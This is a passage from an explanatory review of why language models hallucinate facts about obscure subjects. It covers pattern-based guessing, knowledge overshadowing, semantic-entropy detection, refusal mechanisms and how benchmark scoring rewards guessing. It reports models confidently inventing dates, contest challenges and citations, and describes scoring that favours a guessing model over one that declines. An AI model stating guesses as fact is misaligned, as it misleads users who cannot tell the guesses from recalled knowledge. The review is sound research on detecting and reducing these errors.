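The closed world removes the problem of unseen facts, which lets Guo and Li isolate the effect of memory. But it also treats every true claim outside the stored set as false. If someone asks when an obscure bridge was built, a correct answer is useful even if the model inferred the year from other facts about the bridge and never saw it stated. In the closed world that answer counts as an error, so the best strategy there may be too cautious for ordinary use.

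All three results rely on some version of the assumption that facts are random, which is their strongest simplification. In Wang and colleagues' quiz, all wrong digits are equally wrong, and a learner that hasn't stored the answer is right one time in ten. But real facts often follow patterns. For example, a steel suspension bridge is unlikely to date from 1200, and a surname is often a clue to nationality. When a model lacks a specific fact, these patterns make it right more often than the calculations predict, but they also make its wrong answers more believable.

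## How a model builds an answer it does not have

A model that hasn't stored a minor footballer's date of birth has still learned a lot about footballers, names and dates of birth in general. The answer has to be a day, a month and a year. Footballers' birth years fall within a limited range, and some first names are typical of particular countries and generations. Millions of passages repeat these patterns, so the model learns them well. It can combine them into a plausible date even if it has stored nothing about the man himself.

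During the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues found with invented biographies, a model has little to go on beyond which answers fit the type of question. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) describes a similar stage in a small transformer trained on 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers for each relation. The model had learned which eight answers fitted each relation but did not yet use the subject to choose among them, so its error stayed for a while at log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits per question. The paper calls the same stage in a second model "hallucination", because the answers are of the right kind but often belong to another subject. A large model may never get past this stage for facts that appear too rarely in its training data.

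### What a name gives away

A name can reveal a lot about a person's origins. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested six models on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. The models inferred race from names with up to 84.7% accuracy on balanced samples, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method. They were less accurate, at 64.3%, when inferring the religious sect of Lebanese voters. Some names are ambiguous. "Lee", for example, is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries (*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, 2026).

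Names are much less useful for guessing age. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), a model that saw only people's usernames and display names picked the right age group 35% of the time, and its average error was about 10 years. You would get about the same average error if you knew only that a person was born within a certain 40-year period and always guessed the middle of it.

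### One answer, token by token

Suppose a user asks when and where the Norwegian footballer Leif Torvaldsnes was born. The footballer and the probabilities below are invented, but a model would build a real answer the same way.

The reply starts with his name, which the model can copy from the question, and continues with "was born", as many biographies do. The next token could be "in", which would lead to a year or a place, or "on", which would lead to a full date. Biographies often give full dates, so "on" might get a probability of 70%. Once the model has written "on", the sentence needs an exact day, although nothing in the weights specifies one.

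The numbers from 1 to 31 now get about 3% each, and the model picks 14. The twelve months get about 8% each, and it picks March. Tokenizers split years in different ways, so suppose this one splits 1938 into "19" and "38". The word "footballer" almost rules out the centuries before organised football, and "Leif" is more common among older Norwegians than younger ones, so "19" is nearly certain. Every year from 1920 to 1959 fits about equally well, so "38" gets about 2.5%. If the user had said that Torvaldsnes played in the 1960s, the range might shrink to 20 years and the probability of each would double.

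The model next produces the place. The word "Norwegian" excludes most of the world's towns, and larger towns get more probability because more people come from them. The surname may also help, because it ends in the Norwegian word for a headland, as many coastal place names do. Bergen might therefore get 15%, and an inland town of the same size less.

The finished sentence gives his birth as 14 March 1938 in Bergen. It is grammatical and plausible because every token fits patterns the model learned from a huge number of biographies. Nearly all the uncertainty, about 17 bits, is in the day, month, year and town, so the chance that all four are right is about one in 100,000.

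The model also takes its own earlier tokens as input. If the reply continues, "1938" makes a debut in the late 1950s likely and a career before the Second World War almost impossible. Later details therefore tend to agree with the invented date, so a reader who checks the account for consistency may find nothing wrong.

### A famous birth year and an obscure one

For Albert Einstein, a model might put 99% of its probability on 1879. If it spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 40 other years, its uncertainty is only 0.13 bits. For Torvaldsnes, with 40 equally likely years, the uncertainty is log<sub>2</sub> 40, or about 5.3 bits, and the best possible guess is right 2.5% of the time. A guess near the middle of the range has a 27.5% chance of being within five years of the truth, which may be good enough for a reader who only wants the period. But a reader can't tell from the wording of "born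 in 1879" and "born in 1938" which year the model had stored.

Asking the question again doesn't always reveal that an answer is a guess. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, two separate replies about Torvaldsnes will give the same year only one time in 40, and the disagreement is a warning. If it always picks the most probable token, it can give 1938 every time, even when 1938 is only a fraction of a percentage point more probable than the other years.

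Language models produce guesses and recalled facts differently. For each model they tested, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, sorted prompts by whether the model recalled the exact fact, relied on a shortcut such as a cue in a name, or guessed. Exact recall depended mainly on feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. Shortcuts and guesses depended more on late feed-forward layers at the last token of the prompt. These differences do not by themselves mean that a model can use them to express doubt.

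### When a guess is good enough

A guess is useful when the cues leave few possible answers. A model may have stored nothing about a particular village in Portugal, but if it guesses that people there speak Portuguese, it will almost certainly be right. For a Swiss village, the country doesn't determine the language, but the form of the village's name is often enough to tell whether people speak German, French or Italian.

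The table shows how quickly guesses become worthless as the number of possibilities grows. It assumes that the remaining possibilities are equally likely.

| Question | Possibilities left | Bits missing | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a Portuguese village | Practically one | Near 0 | Nearly 100% |
| Footballer's decade of birth | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Year of birth | 40 | 5.3 | 2.5% |
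| Exact date of birth | 14,610 | 13.8 | 0.007% |
| Title of a paper (ten words) | About a trillion | 40 | One in a trillion |

The last row assumes about 4 bits per word, the rate at which Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia. A researcher's name and field might make the title easier to predict, but even at 2 bits per word the chance of getting all ten words right would be one in a million. A model that hasn't stored a title can therefore produce one that suits the author but belongs to no existing paper.

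*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which tested factual recall in 201 models, found a similar contrast between kinds of question. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions that asked for a year, such as when an institution was founded, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Li suggests that a model that doesn't decline to answer can give any plausible four-digit number. Capitals also appear far more often in training text, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

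Guesses about people's work fall between these extremes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described Zhongzhi Luan, who works on computer architecture, as an artificial intelligence researcher. It also placed Geoffrey Ye Li, an expert on wireless communications, in machine learning. Li, the paper's author, suggests that the model confused Geoffrey Ye Li with colleagues of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A simpler explanation for both errors is that machine learning is a good guess for a computer scientist about whom the model has no information. Li left AI researchers out of the test because their field is too easy to predict.

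### A contest with invented challenges

The same paper gives an example of a model that had stored a subject without its details. Hackergame is an annual hacking contest organised by the Linux user group at the University of Science and Technology of China. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, recognised the contest and described its format correctly. When Li asked for the names of the contest's challenges, it listed "Hello World", "Maze", "Calculator", "Reverse Engineering" and "Quantum Computing", none of which is a real Hackergame challenge.

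Each name the model gave is plausible for a hacking contest, so the model had evidently learned the general pattern. But general knowledge of hacking contests would not lead it to the real titles from the 2023 contest, which included "Kitty Quiz", "Travel Photo 3.0" and "HTTP Stamp Album".

In two separate tests, GPT-4o also gave the same list for all nine years from 2015 to 2023. We would expect this if the weights didn't link any year to a particular challenge. If the model wrote all nine lists in a single reply, the first would also have given it a pattern for the others.

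A model could get one fact about the contest right and others wrong. Of the 12 models tested, only DeepSeek's V4-Pro correctly dated the first contest to 2014, but it too invented generic challenges, such as "classical cryptography". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months after GPT-4o, listed about 19 real titles from the 2023 contest.

### How well-known facts displace rare ones

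A wrong answer can also come from a real fact that belongs to a similar but more common question. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *knowledge overshadowing* for cases in which one condition in a question outweighs another. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model gave the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. A Qwen model gave Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a famous African machine learning researcher. DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. In GPT-4's answer about the novel *Choke*, the famous title also outweighed the date in the question.

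To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues consider training sentences that share some words *X*. In *m* of them, a distinguishing part *a* goes with answer *A*, and in a smaller number *n*, a different part *b* goes with answer *B*. They then compare how readily the model gives the common answer *A* in the two cases:

$$R = \frac{p(A \mid X, b)}{p(A \mid X, a)} .$$

If *R* is 0, the model never gives *A* where *B* is correct. If *R* is 1, it gives *A* equally often in both cases, so the distinguishing part has no effect.

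One training set contains questions about where an event took place, and the answer is Dubai five times as often as Istanbul. A model that ignores the descriptions of the events does best by giving Dubai a probability of 5/6, which leaves an average loss of 0.65 bits per answer. If the ratio were 100 to 1, ignoring the descriptions would leave only 0.08 bits. The more lopsided the data, the less a model can reduce its average loss by learning which events have the rarer answer.

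Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens and varied three quantities. The first was the relative popularity *P* = *m*/*n*, from 2 to 100. The second was the relative length *L*, the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the question, so *L* is 7. The third was the model's size *S*, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. With the other two held fixed, each followed a logarithmic rule:

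$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c},$$

where the Greek letters and the values with subscript *c* are constants fitted to the data. Going from a ratio of 2:1 to 10:1 therefore raises *R* as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rule can't hold indefinitely, since a logarithm has no upper limit and a probability does. But it also predicted error rates when Zhang and colleagues trained existing models further on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

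In the popularity result, recall depends on how often the model saw a fact relative to similarly worded facts, not only on how often it saw the fact itself. Even when asked about a fairly common fact, the model can answer with a much more common one that shares most of its wording.

The claim that larger models are more prone to overshadowing is harder to accept as a general rule. It seems to conflict with the evidence from Gu and colleagues, and from DeepSeek's two model sizes, that larger models recall more rare facts. The experiment compared models from several families, so size wasn't the only difference. The measure is also based on sentences from the training data, so a model that had memorised all of them would score zero. The result may therefore depend on how long the models were trained and on how little data.

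Evidence from real training text is less precise. When Zhang and colleagues asked the open model OLMo to name outstanding female AI scientists, it included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of the more common combination in the training text and none of the rarer one. But the count must be incomplete or too narrow, because OLMo also correctly named Fei-Fei Li.

Sometimes a model has stored enough to answer correctly, but a common answer outscores the right one. Zhang and colleagues removed one word at a time from a question to find a word that hardly affected the prediction. They then lowered each answer's score according to how probable it was without that word, so "Yoshua Bengio" would score lower if it was just as likely without "African" in the question. On one of their test sets, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters,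 from 21.6% to 49.5%.

### Whether different models make the same guess

If guesses came only from patterns that all models learn, two models that both lack a fact should often give the same wrong answer. Li tested this on 400 questions about obscure subjects. For each pair of models, he took the questions that both answered wrongly, leaving out refusals, and calculated how often the two wrong answers matched. The software always picked the most probable token, to keep random sampling from affecting the answers.

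Models that share weights, such as versions of the same model with different settings, matched on roughly 30% to 55% of these questions. Among pairs from different companies with at least ten shared errors, the median match rate was 0% and the mean was 2%.

Models that had learned the same patterns could still agree this rarely. Suppose two models both narrow a birth year down to the same 40 years and each picks one independently. When both are wrong, they will match one time in 39, or 2.6%, close to the mean that Li found. The range comes from the shared patterns, and small differences in each model's weights determine which year is slightly more probable than the rest. Some of the low agreement may also come from the scoring, if two models named the same wrong research field in different words.

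Each comparison between two models relies on only a few shared errors, so some models will match by luck. If unrelated models give the same wrong answer on 2.5% of the questions they both miss, about one pair in 40 will match on at least two out of ten, and Li compared about 14,000 pairs. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, which gave the same wrong answer as Llama 3 70B on 6 of 12 questions and also matched several other companies' models unusually often. Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text written by other models, which could pass on their errors.

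Models agree on wrong answers much more often when there are few to choose from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often, so even good models evidently favor certain wrong options.

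Different models can also invent the same answer to an open question if the patterns they learned point strongly enough to it. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that models wrote in the programming language Rust, including references to packages and modules that don't exist. About 55% of the invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other invented items. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data confuse different models in similar ways. Naming conventions probably contribute too, since a module's name usually describes what it does, and a programmer who had to guess the name might well choose the same one.

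## Why an uncertain guess is stated as fact

A model that has stored nothing about Leif Torvaldsnes, the invented Norwegian footballer, spreads its probability over about 40 birth years but writes only "1938". Calling the model confident about 1938 could mean that the token had a high probability, that the model would give the same year if asked again, that its internal activations mark the answer as known, or that the sentence sounds sure. For Torvaldsnes, the probability is low and repeated answers would differ. The activations may or may not indicate that the name is unfamiliar. The sentence still sounds as sure as one giving Einstein's birth year.

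### Token probabilities

Before developers turn it into an assistant, a language model's probabilities are often well *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why next-token training has this effect. They take every response that the model rates above a certain cutoff, multiply the probabilities of those responses by a factor *s*, and rescale everything so that the total stays at 1. At *s* = 1 nothing changes. As *s* moves away from 1, the training loss *L* changes at the rate

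$$\left|\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \left|\hat{p}(A) - p(A)\right| ,$$

where *A* is the set of responses above the cutoff, *p̂*(*A*) is the share of the model's own output that falls in this set, and *p*(*A*) is the share of real text that does. If the two shares differ, a small change in *s* would lower the loss. A large model can easily learn such an adjustment, so training should remove most of the gap. The argument covers a single cutoff, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

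It also stops applying once developers move on to reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers instead of predictions and left GPT-4 less calibrated.

When a topic is rare in the training data, a model usually gives the right answer a low probability, because the gains from seeing a fact a few times fade. The model can still be perfectly calibrated. For example, if it gives 40 possible years a 2.5% chance each, it is calibrated if each year turns out to be right 2.5% of the time.

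This low probability is easy to miss in a whole sentence. If the sentence about Torvaldsnes's birth has 20 tokens, its 17 bits of uncertainty average less than one bit per token, compared with about three for ordinary text, based on Chinchilla's results on Wikipedia. By that average, the invented date looks more certain than most prose because the name and stock phrases around it are so predictable.

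Some companies don't show token probabilities to users. An easy substitute is to run the answer through a separate open model and compute the entropy from that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the answer. The difference matters most for obscure facts, since the two models may have stored different ones.

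### Asking again and comparing meanings

Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability between them, although they give the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) removes the uncertainty about phrasing by measuring uncertainty over meanings.

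Their software puts the same question to the model ten times and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the answers can vary. It then sorts the answers into groups. For each new answer, a second model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges whether it implies an answer already in a group and whether that answer implies the new one, given the question. If both hold, the new answer joins the group. If it fits no group, it starts its own. Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the sums so that they total 1, and computes

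$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log_2 P(c),$$

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. This is the *semantic entropy*, given here in bits. Where token probabilities aren't available, *P*(*c*) can simply be the share of answers in the group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well.

Suppose the ten answers about Einstein are worded differently but all give 1879. They form one group, so the semantic entropy is zero, whereas counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits. Ten answers about Torvaldsnes, drawn from 40 equally likely years, would contain about nine different years and have a semantic entropy of about 3.1 bits. The maximum for ten answers is 3.3 bits, so the measure can separate a guess from a recalled fact, but it gives nearly the same value for 40 possibilities as for 4,000.

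Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does. It answered that the protein inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR. Its other answers were that STARD10 organises the cell's internal skeleton, suppresses genetic recombination and regulates fat metabolism. Only the last is close to the reference answer, that STARD10 transfers lipids. Each answer was a complete, specific sentence with no hedge.

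Across five question sets and six models, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where chance would give 50%. The rate was 79% for semantic entropy, 69% for entropy over exact wordings, and 70% for asking the model whether its own best answer was true. Semantic entropy therefore ranks about one pair in five incorrectly, although some of those wrong answers came from mistakes it was not designed to detect. The models date from 2023, and self-assessment improved with model size, so the ranking of the methods may have changed.

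In the same study, GPT-4 also wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online, and the researchers labelled 150 claims from the biographies as true or false. Software turned each claim into questions, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers scored the claim by how much the answers differed in meaning. These scores picked out false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true. But all 21 people are obscure, so the test doesn't show how disagreement between answers changes with a person's popularity.

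Newer models also give scattered answers. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month first), 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Wrong answers that hardly vary

Low token probabilities and scattered answers are evidence that models are most uncertain on sparse topics, but this is true only on average. Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method can't detect an error that a model makes every time, for example because its training text repeats a misconception.

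Models make such errors on sparse topics too. When a common fact overshadows a rare one, the model may put most of its probability on the common answer. GPT-4 may have made this kind of error when answering about the lesser-known novel called *Choke*. GPT-4o gave the same invented list of Hackergame challenges for nine different years, so anyone who took consistency as a sign of knowledge would have trusted it.

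Even a calibrated model makes confident errors about exceptions. Suppose people speak German in 90% of the villages with a certain type of name and French in the rest. A model that has stored nothing about any of these villages gives German a probability of 90% each time. When asked repeatedly about a French-speaking village, it will still answer German about nine times out of ten, and the semantic entropy will be only about 0.5 bits. Its output doesn't distinguish this village from the German-speaking ones. Guo and Li's theorem describes a more extreme case, in which a model with too little memory gives some false claims exactly the same confidence as facts.

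Uncertainty can also be high on a well-documented subject. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. A question with several right answers, such as one asking for the title of a book by a famous author, would cause the same problem.

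A detector can also miss disagreement because of how it groups the answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by sorting 25 repeated answers according to whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy is zero if all 25 contradict the claim, just as it is if all 25 support it. If a model picked a birth year from 40 possibilities, nearly all the new answers would contradict the claimed year, so the entropy would be low even though the model was guessing.

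A subject's obscurity therefore affects the model's uncertainty only indirectly. That uncertainty depends on how much the available cues narrow down the possible answers, and the cues can favor a wrong one.

### What the activations reveal

Asking a question ten times takes roughly ten times as much computation as asking it once, which is one reason to look for uncertainty inside the network. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains simple linear classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activations, and reports that they work across several models and tasks. The activations therefore contain information about how much the answers would vary. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained to predict correctness directly was less reliable, and its performance fell when questions differed from its training questions. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant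 to catch unusual questions.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific signal. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that split a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components tracked whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film. By strengthening these components, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

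The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before its training as an assistant, yet the components still controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that assistant training repurposed an existing familiarity signal. The same components also disrupted the attention that normally carries an entity's attributes to the end of the question, where the model needs them to answer.

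### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a more detailed account of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers traced which internal components, or *features*, strengthen or weaken others while the model produces an answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Features that mark the text as an assistant's reply directly activate features for being unable to answer, and names in general activate features for an unknown name. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, also activates its own features, which suppress the features that would lead to a refusal, so the model can answer. If the question is which sport Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan favour "basketball", and the word "sport" activates general features that favour any sport, including basketball.

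A model can recognise a name without having stored the requested fact. Suppose it has often seen a researcher's name but hasn't stored the title of any of their papers. Recognising the name still suppresses the refusal. No specific feature supplies a title, so general patterns for paper titles determine the answer. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence of this in a real error, in which the model recognised an author but failed to name one of their papers correctly.

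The researchers also tested the mechanism by changing the features directly. Depending on which features they changed, the model either answered questions it lacked the information to answer or declined to give information it had.

This account fits what the frequency studies found about stored facts. A name appears every time anyone writes about the person or thing it refers to, so it becomes familiar long before most of the facts do. For example, the name Trinity College, Oxford, becomes familiar long before the identity of its sister college.

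The evidence comes from one small model that Anthropic has since replaced. The researchers published cases in which their method worked, and they say that in many others it didn't produce a satisfactory explanation. They also leave open whether the model has any better information about its own knowledge than a guess based on how familiar the name is.

### Half-known and invented subjects

If familiarity stops models from refusing to answer, they should decline more often when a subject doesn't exist than when it is real but obscure. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with 350 short questions about art, research, geography, history and science. In art and research, they asked the same kinds of question about two sets of subjects. The niche set contained real works by lesser-known artists and real papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other contained artworks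 and papers they had made up. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents a work by the nonexistent Aisha K. Belmonte.

Models mostly struggled with niche subjects and were more likely to decline to answer questions about invented ones. The pattern was similar in art and research. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure subject often leaves enough of a trace in the weights to make an answer seem possible, while an invented subject usually leaves none.

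The study didn't look inside the models, so other explanations remain possible. A model could decline to answer because a name sounds invented, as "Mount Everbriar" does in the geography questions. The niche questions also asked for details that few documents contain, such as an artwork's dimensions or a paper's registration number. But the result is consistent with the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so false answers stated as fact may be most common for subjects about which a model has a little information rather than none.

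GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often when it reasoned first, especially on niche subjects, while DeepSeek's models declined less often. Kirichenko and colleagues, whom Fan and colleagues cite, had earlier found that reasoning makes models decline less.

### HalluHard with and without search

The main part of *HalluHard* tests models in longer conversations. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions until the tested model has answered three times. In the first three subjects, the instructions require a citation for every factual claim.

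An automated judge then extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support what the model attributes to it. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks whole answers for nonexistent packages, functions and options. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming.

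The table shows the percentage of claims, or of answers in programming, that the judge counted as hallucinations.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
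| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. But the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 in programming.

A true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to a paper that doesn't contain it, so an 84% hallucination rate doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. Without search, the model has to reproduce from its weights both the fact and the document that states it, and the link between them is often much rarer in training text than the fact itself. In the research conversations, Opus 4.5 without search gave a wrong or nonexistent reference for 38.6% of its claims, while 83.9% failed the content check. With search, these figures fell to 7.0% and 29.5%.

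The judge is fairly reliable. On a sample of more than 120 claims, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of content checks. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content checks. The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-5 without reasoning made things up more often about a programming language that far fewer people use. It did so in 29% of its answers about Python, one of the most widely used languages, and in 62% of its answers about Elixir.

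Errors also carried over from one answer to the next. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversations continued. In programming they fell, probably because the questions became narrower. Between 4% and 20% of the false references in research conversations, depending on the model, appeared again in a later answer. Like Torvaldsnes's invented birth year, a false reference influences what the model writes next.

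### The wording

A model writes "1938" rather than "probably 1938" partly because of the text it learned from. People who write "was born on" usually have the date in front of them, so a plain date almost always follows the phrase. The model learns this pattern from thousands of biographies and uses it whether or not it has stored the date. Next-token training does teach it to hedge where human writers hedge, for example about the birth of a medieval saint, but they hedge there because historians are unsure of the date, which is unrelated to whether the model has stored it.

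A guess can look oddly precise. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, the chatbots gave three different titles and placed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, and the correct year was 2001. Only Carnegie Mellon was right, and it was worded no differently from the invented details.

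Further training can change how often a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact, and the effects vary widely. The technology news site The Decoder reported 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, at 57%. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time, rather than declining or giving a partly correct answer. The figure was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model can evidently hold more facts than its competitors and still decline less often when it lacks one.

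### What right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so any guess with a chance above zero scores better on average than "I don't know".

Suppose two models each recall the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one model declines to answer and the other guesses, with a 5% chance of being right each time. The guessing model gets 20 more answers right and scores 620 against 600. It also makes 380 false statements, which don't lower its score. A developer who chooses between the two by score will release the one that guesses.

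Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with an invented detail. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guesses.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

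$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} .$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 70% it loses 0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

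With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, a guess at Torvaldsnes's birth year with a 2.5% chance of being right would lose 2.9 points on average. In the example with 1,000 questions, the model that guesses would score 620 − 3 × 380 = −520 points, and the one that declines would still score 600. GPT-5.5 gave 57 correct answers and about 37 wrong ones per hundred questions on AA-Omniscience, so it would score about −54 under the same penalty.

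Some exams for people already deduct points for errors, including India's engineering entrance exam and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold, because different uses call for different levels of caution. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. They call this *behavioural calibration*, and testers could check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds.

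### Objections to the scoring argument

The argument shows which behaviour a score rewards, but not how much hallucination the score causes. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and false answers became rarer. Developers also train models with their own rewards, which may not match public benchmarks. Still, developers compare and advertise models by their benchmark scores, and a training reward that counts only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess. Song, Shi and Zhao, whom Fan and colleagues cite, warned in 2025 that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer.

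Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a clear answer. The HalluHard results partly support this, because both models still made unsupported claims with search switched on. But some of those failures came from sources the models couldn't open or didn't read closely, and changing the penalty alone wouldn't fix that.

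Others may object that three categories are too few. A birth year that is wrong by one is a smaller mistake than a wrong drug dose, and "in the 1930s" is neither a full answer nor a refusal. Kalai and colleagues concede this but defend three categories as a practical improvement on two. They also accept that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and that their scheme doesn't directly reward a model for expressing doubt by leaving out details or asking a question.

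Penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Training a model to abstain could use signals such as semantic entropy, which are informative but far from reliable. If the model instead decides whether to answer by how familiar a name is, it will keep answering many questions it should decline. Instructions alone may not be enough either, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew.

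## Missing from the weights or only hard to recall

The explanations so far mostly assume that a model gets a niche question wrong because its weights don't hold the fact, or hold it too coarsely. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, dispute this for the strongest models. They distinguish facts that a model has *encoded* in its weights from facts that it can *recall* when asked. In their test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded nearly every fact, and most of the models' errors were failures of recall. This could explain why models with ample room for Wikipedia still get facts from Wikipedia wrong.

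### Testing for a stored fact

Outsiders can't examine GPT-5's weights, so Calderon and colleagues test whether the model has stored a fact by recreating the conditions of training. They show it the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the fact. One excerpt, about the Scottish band Love and Money, ends right before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it reads the text and then answers a question about the bassist. It does each task eight times, without reasoning first. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers are right in at least one task.

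A fact counts as known only if the model passes a harder test without the excerpt. Two differently worded *direct* questions ask for the bassist, and two *reverse* questions ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The model must answer each of the four correctly more than half the time.

The table shows the results as percentages of the 2,150 facts in the test, excluding a few the researchers couldn't grade. Gemma 3 is a family of smaller open models from Google.

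| | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 12.2 |
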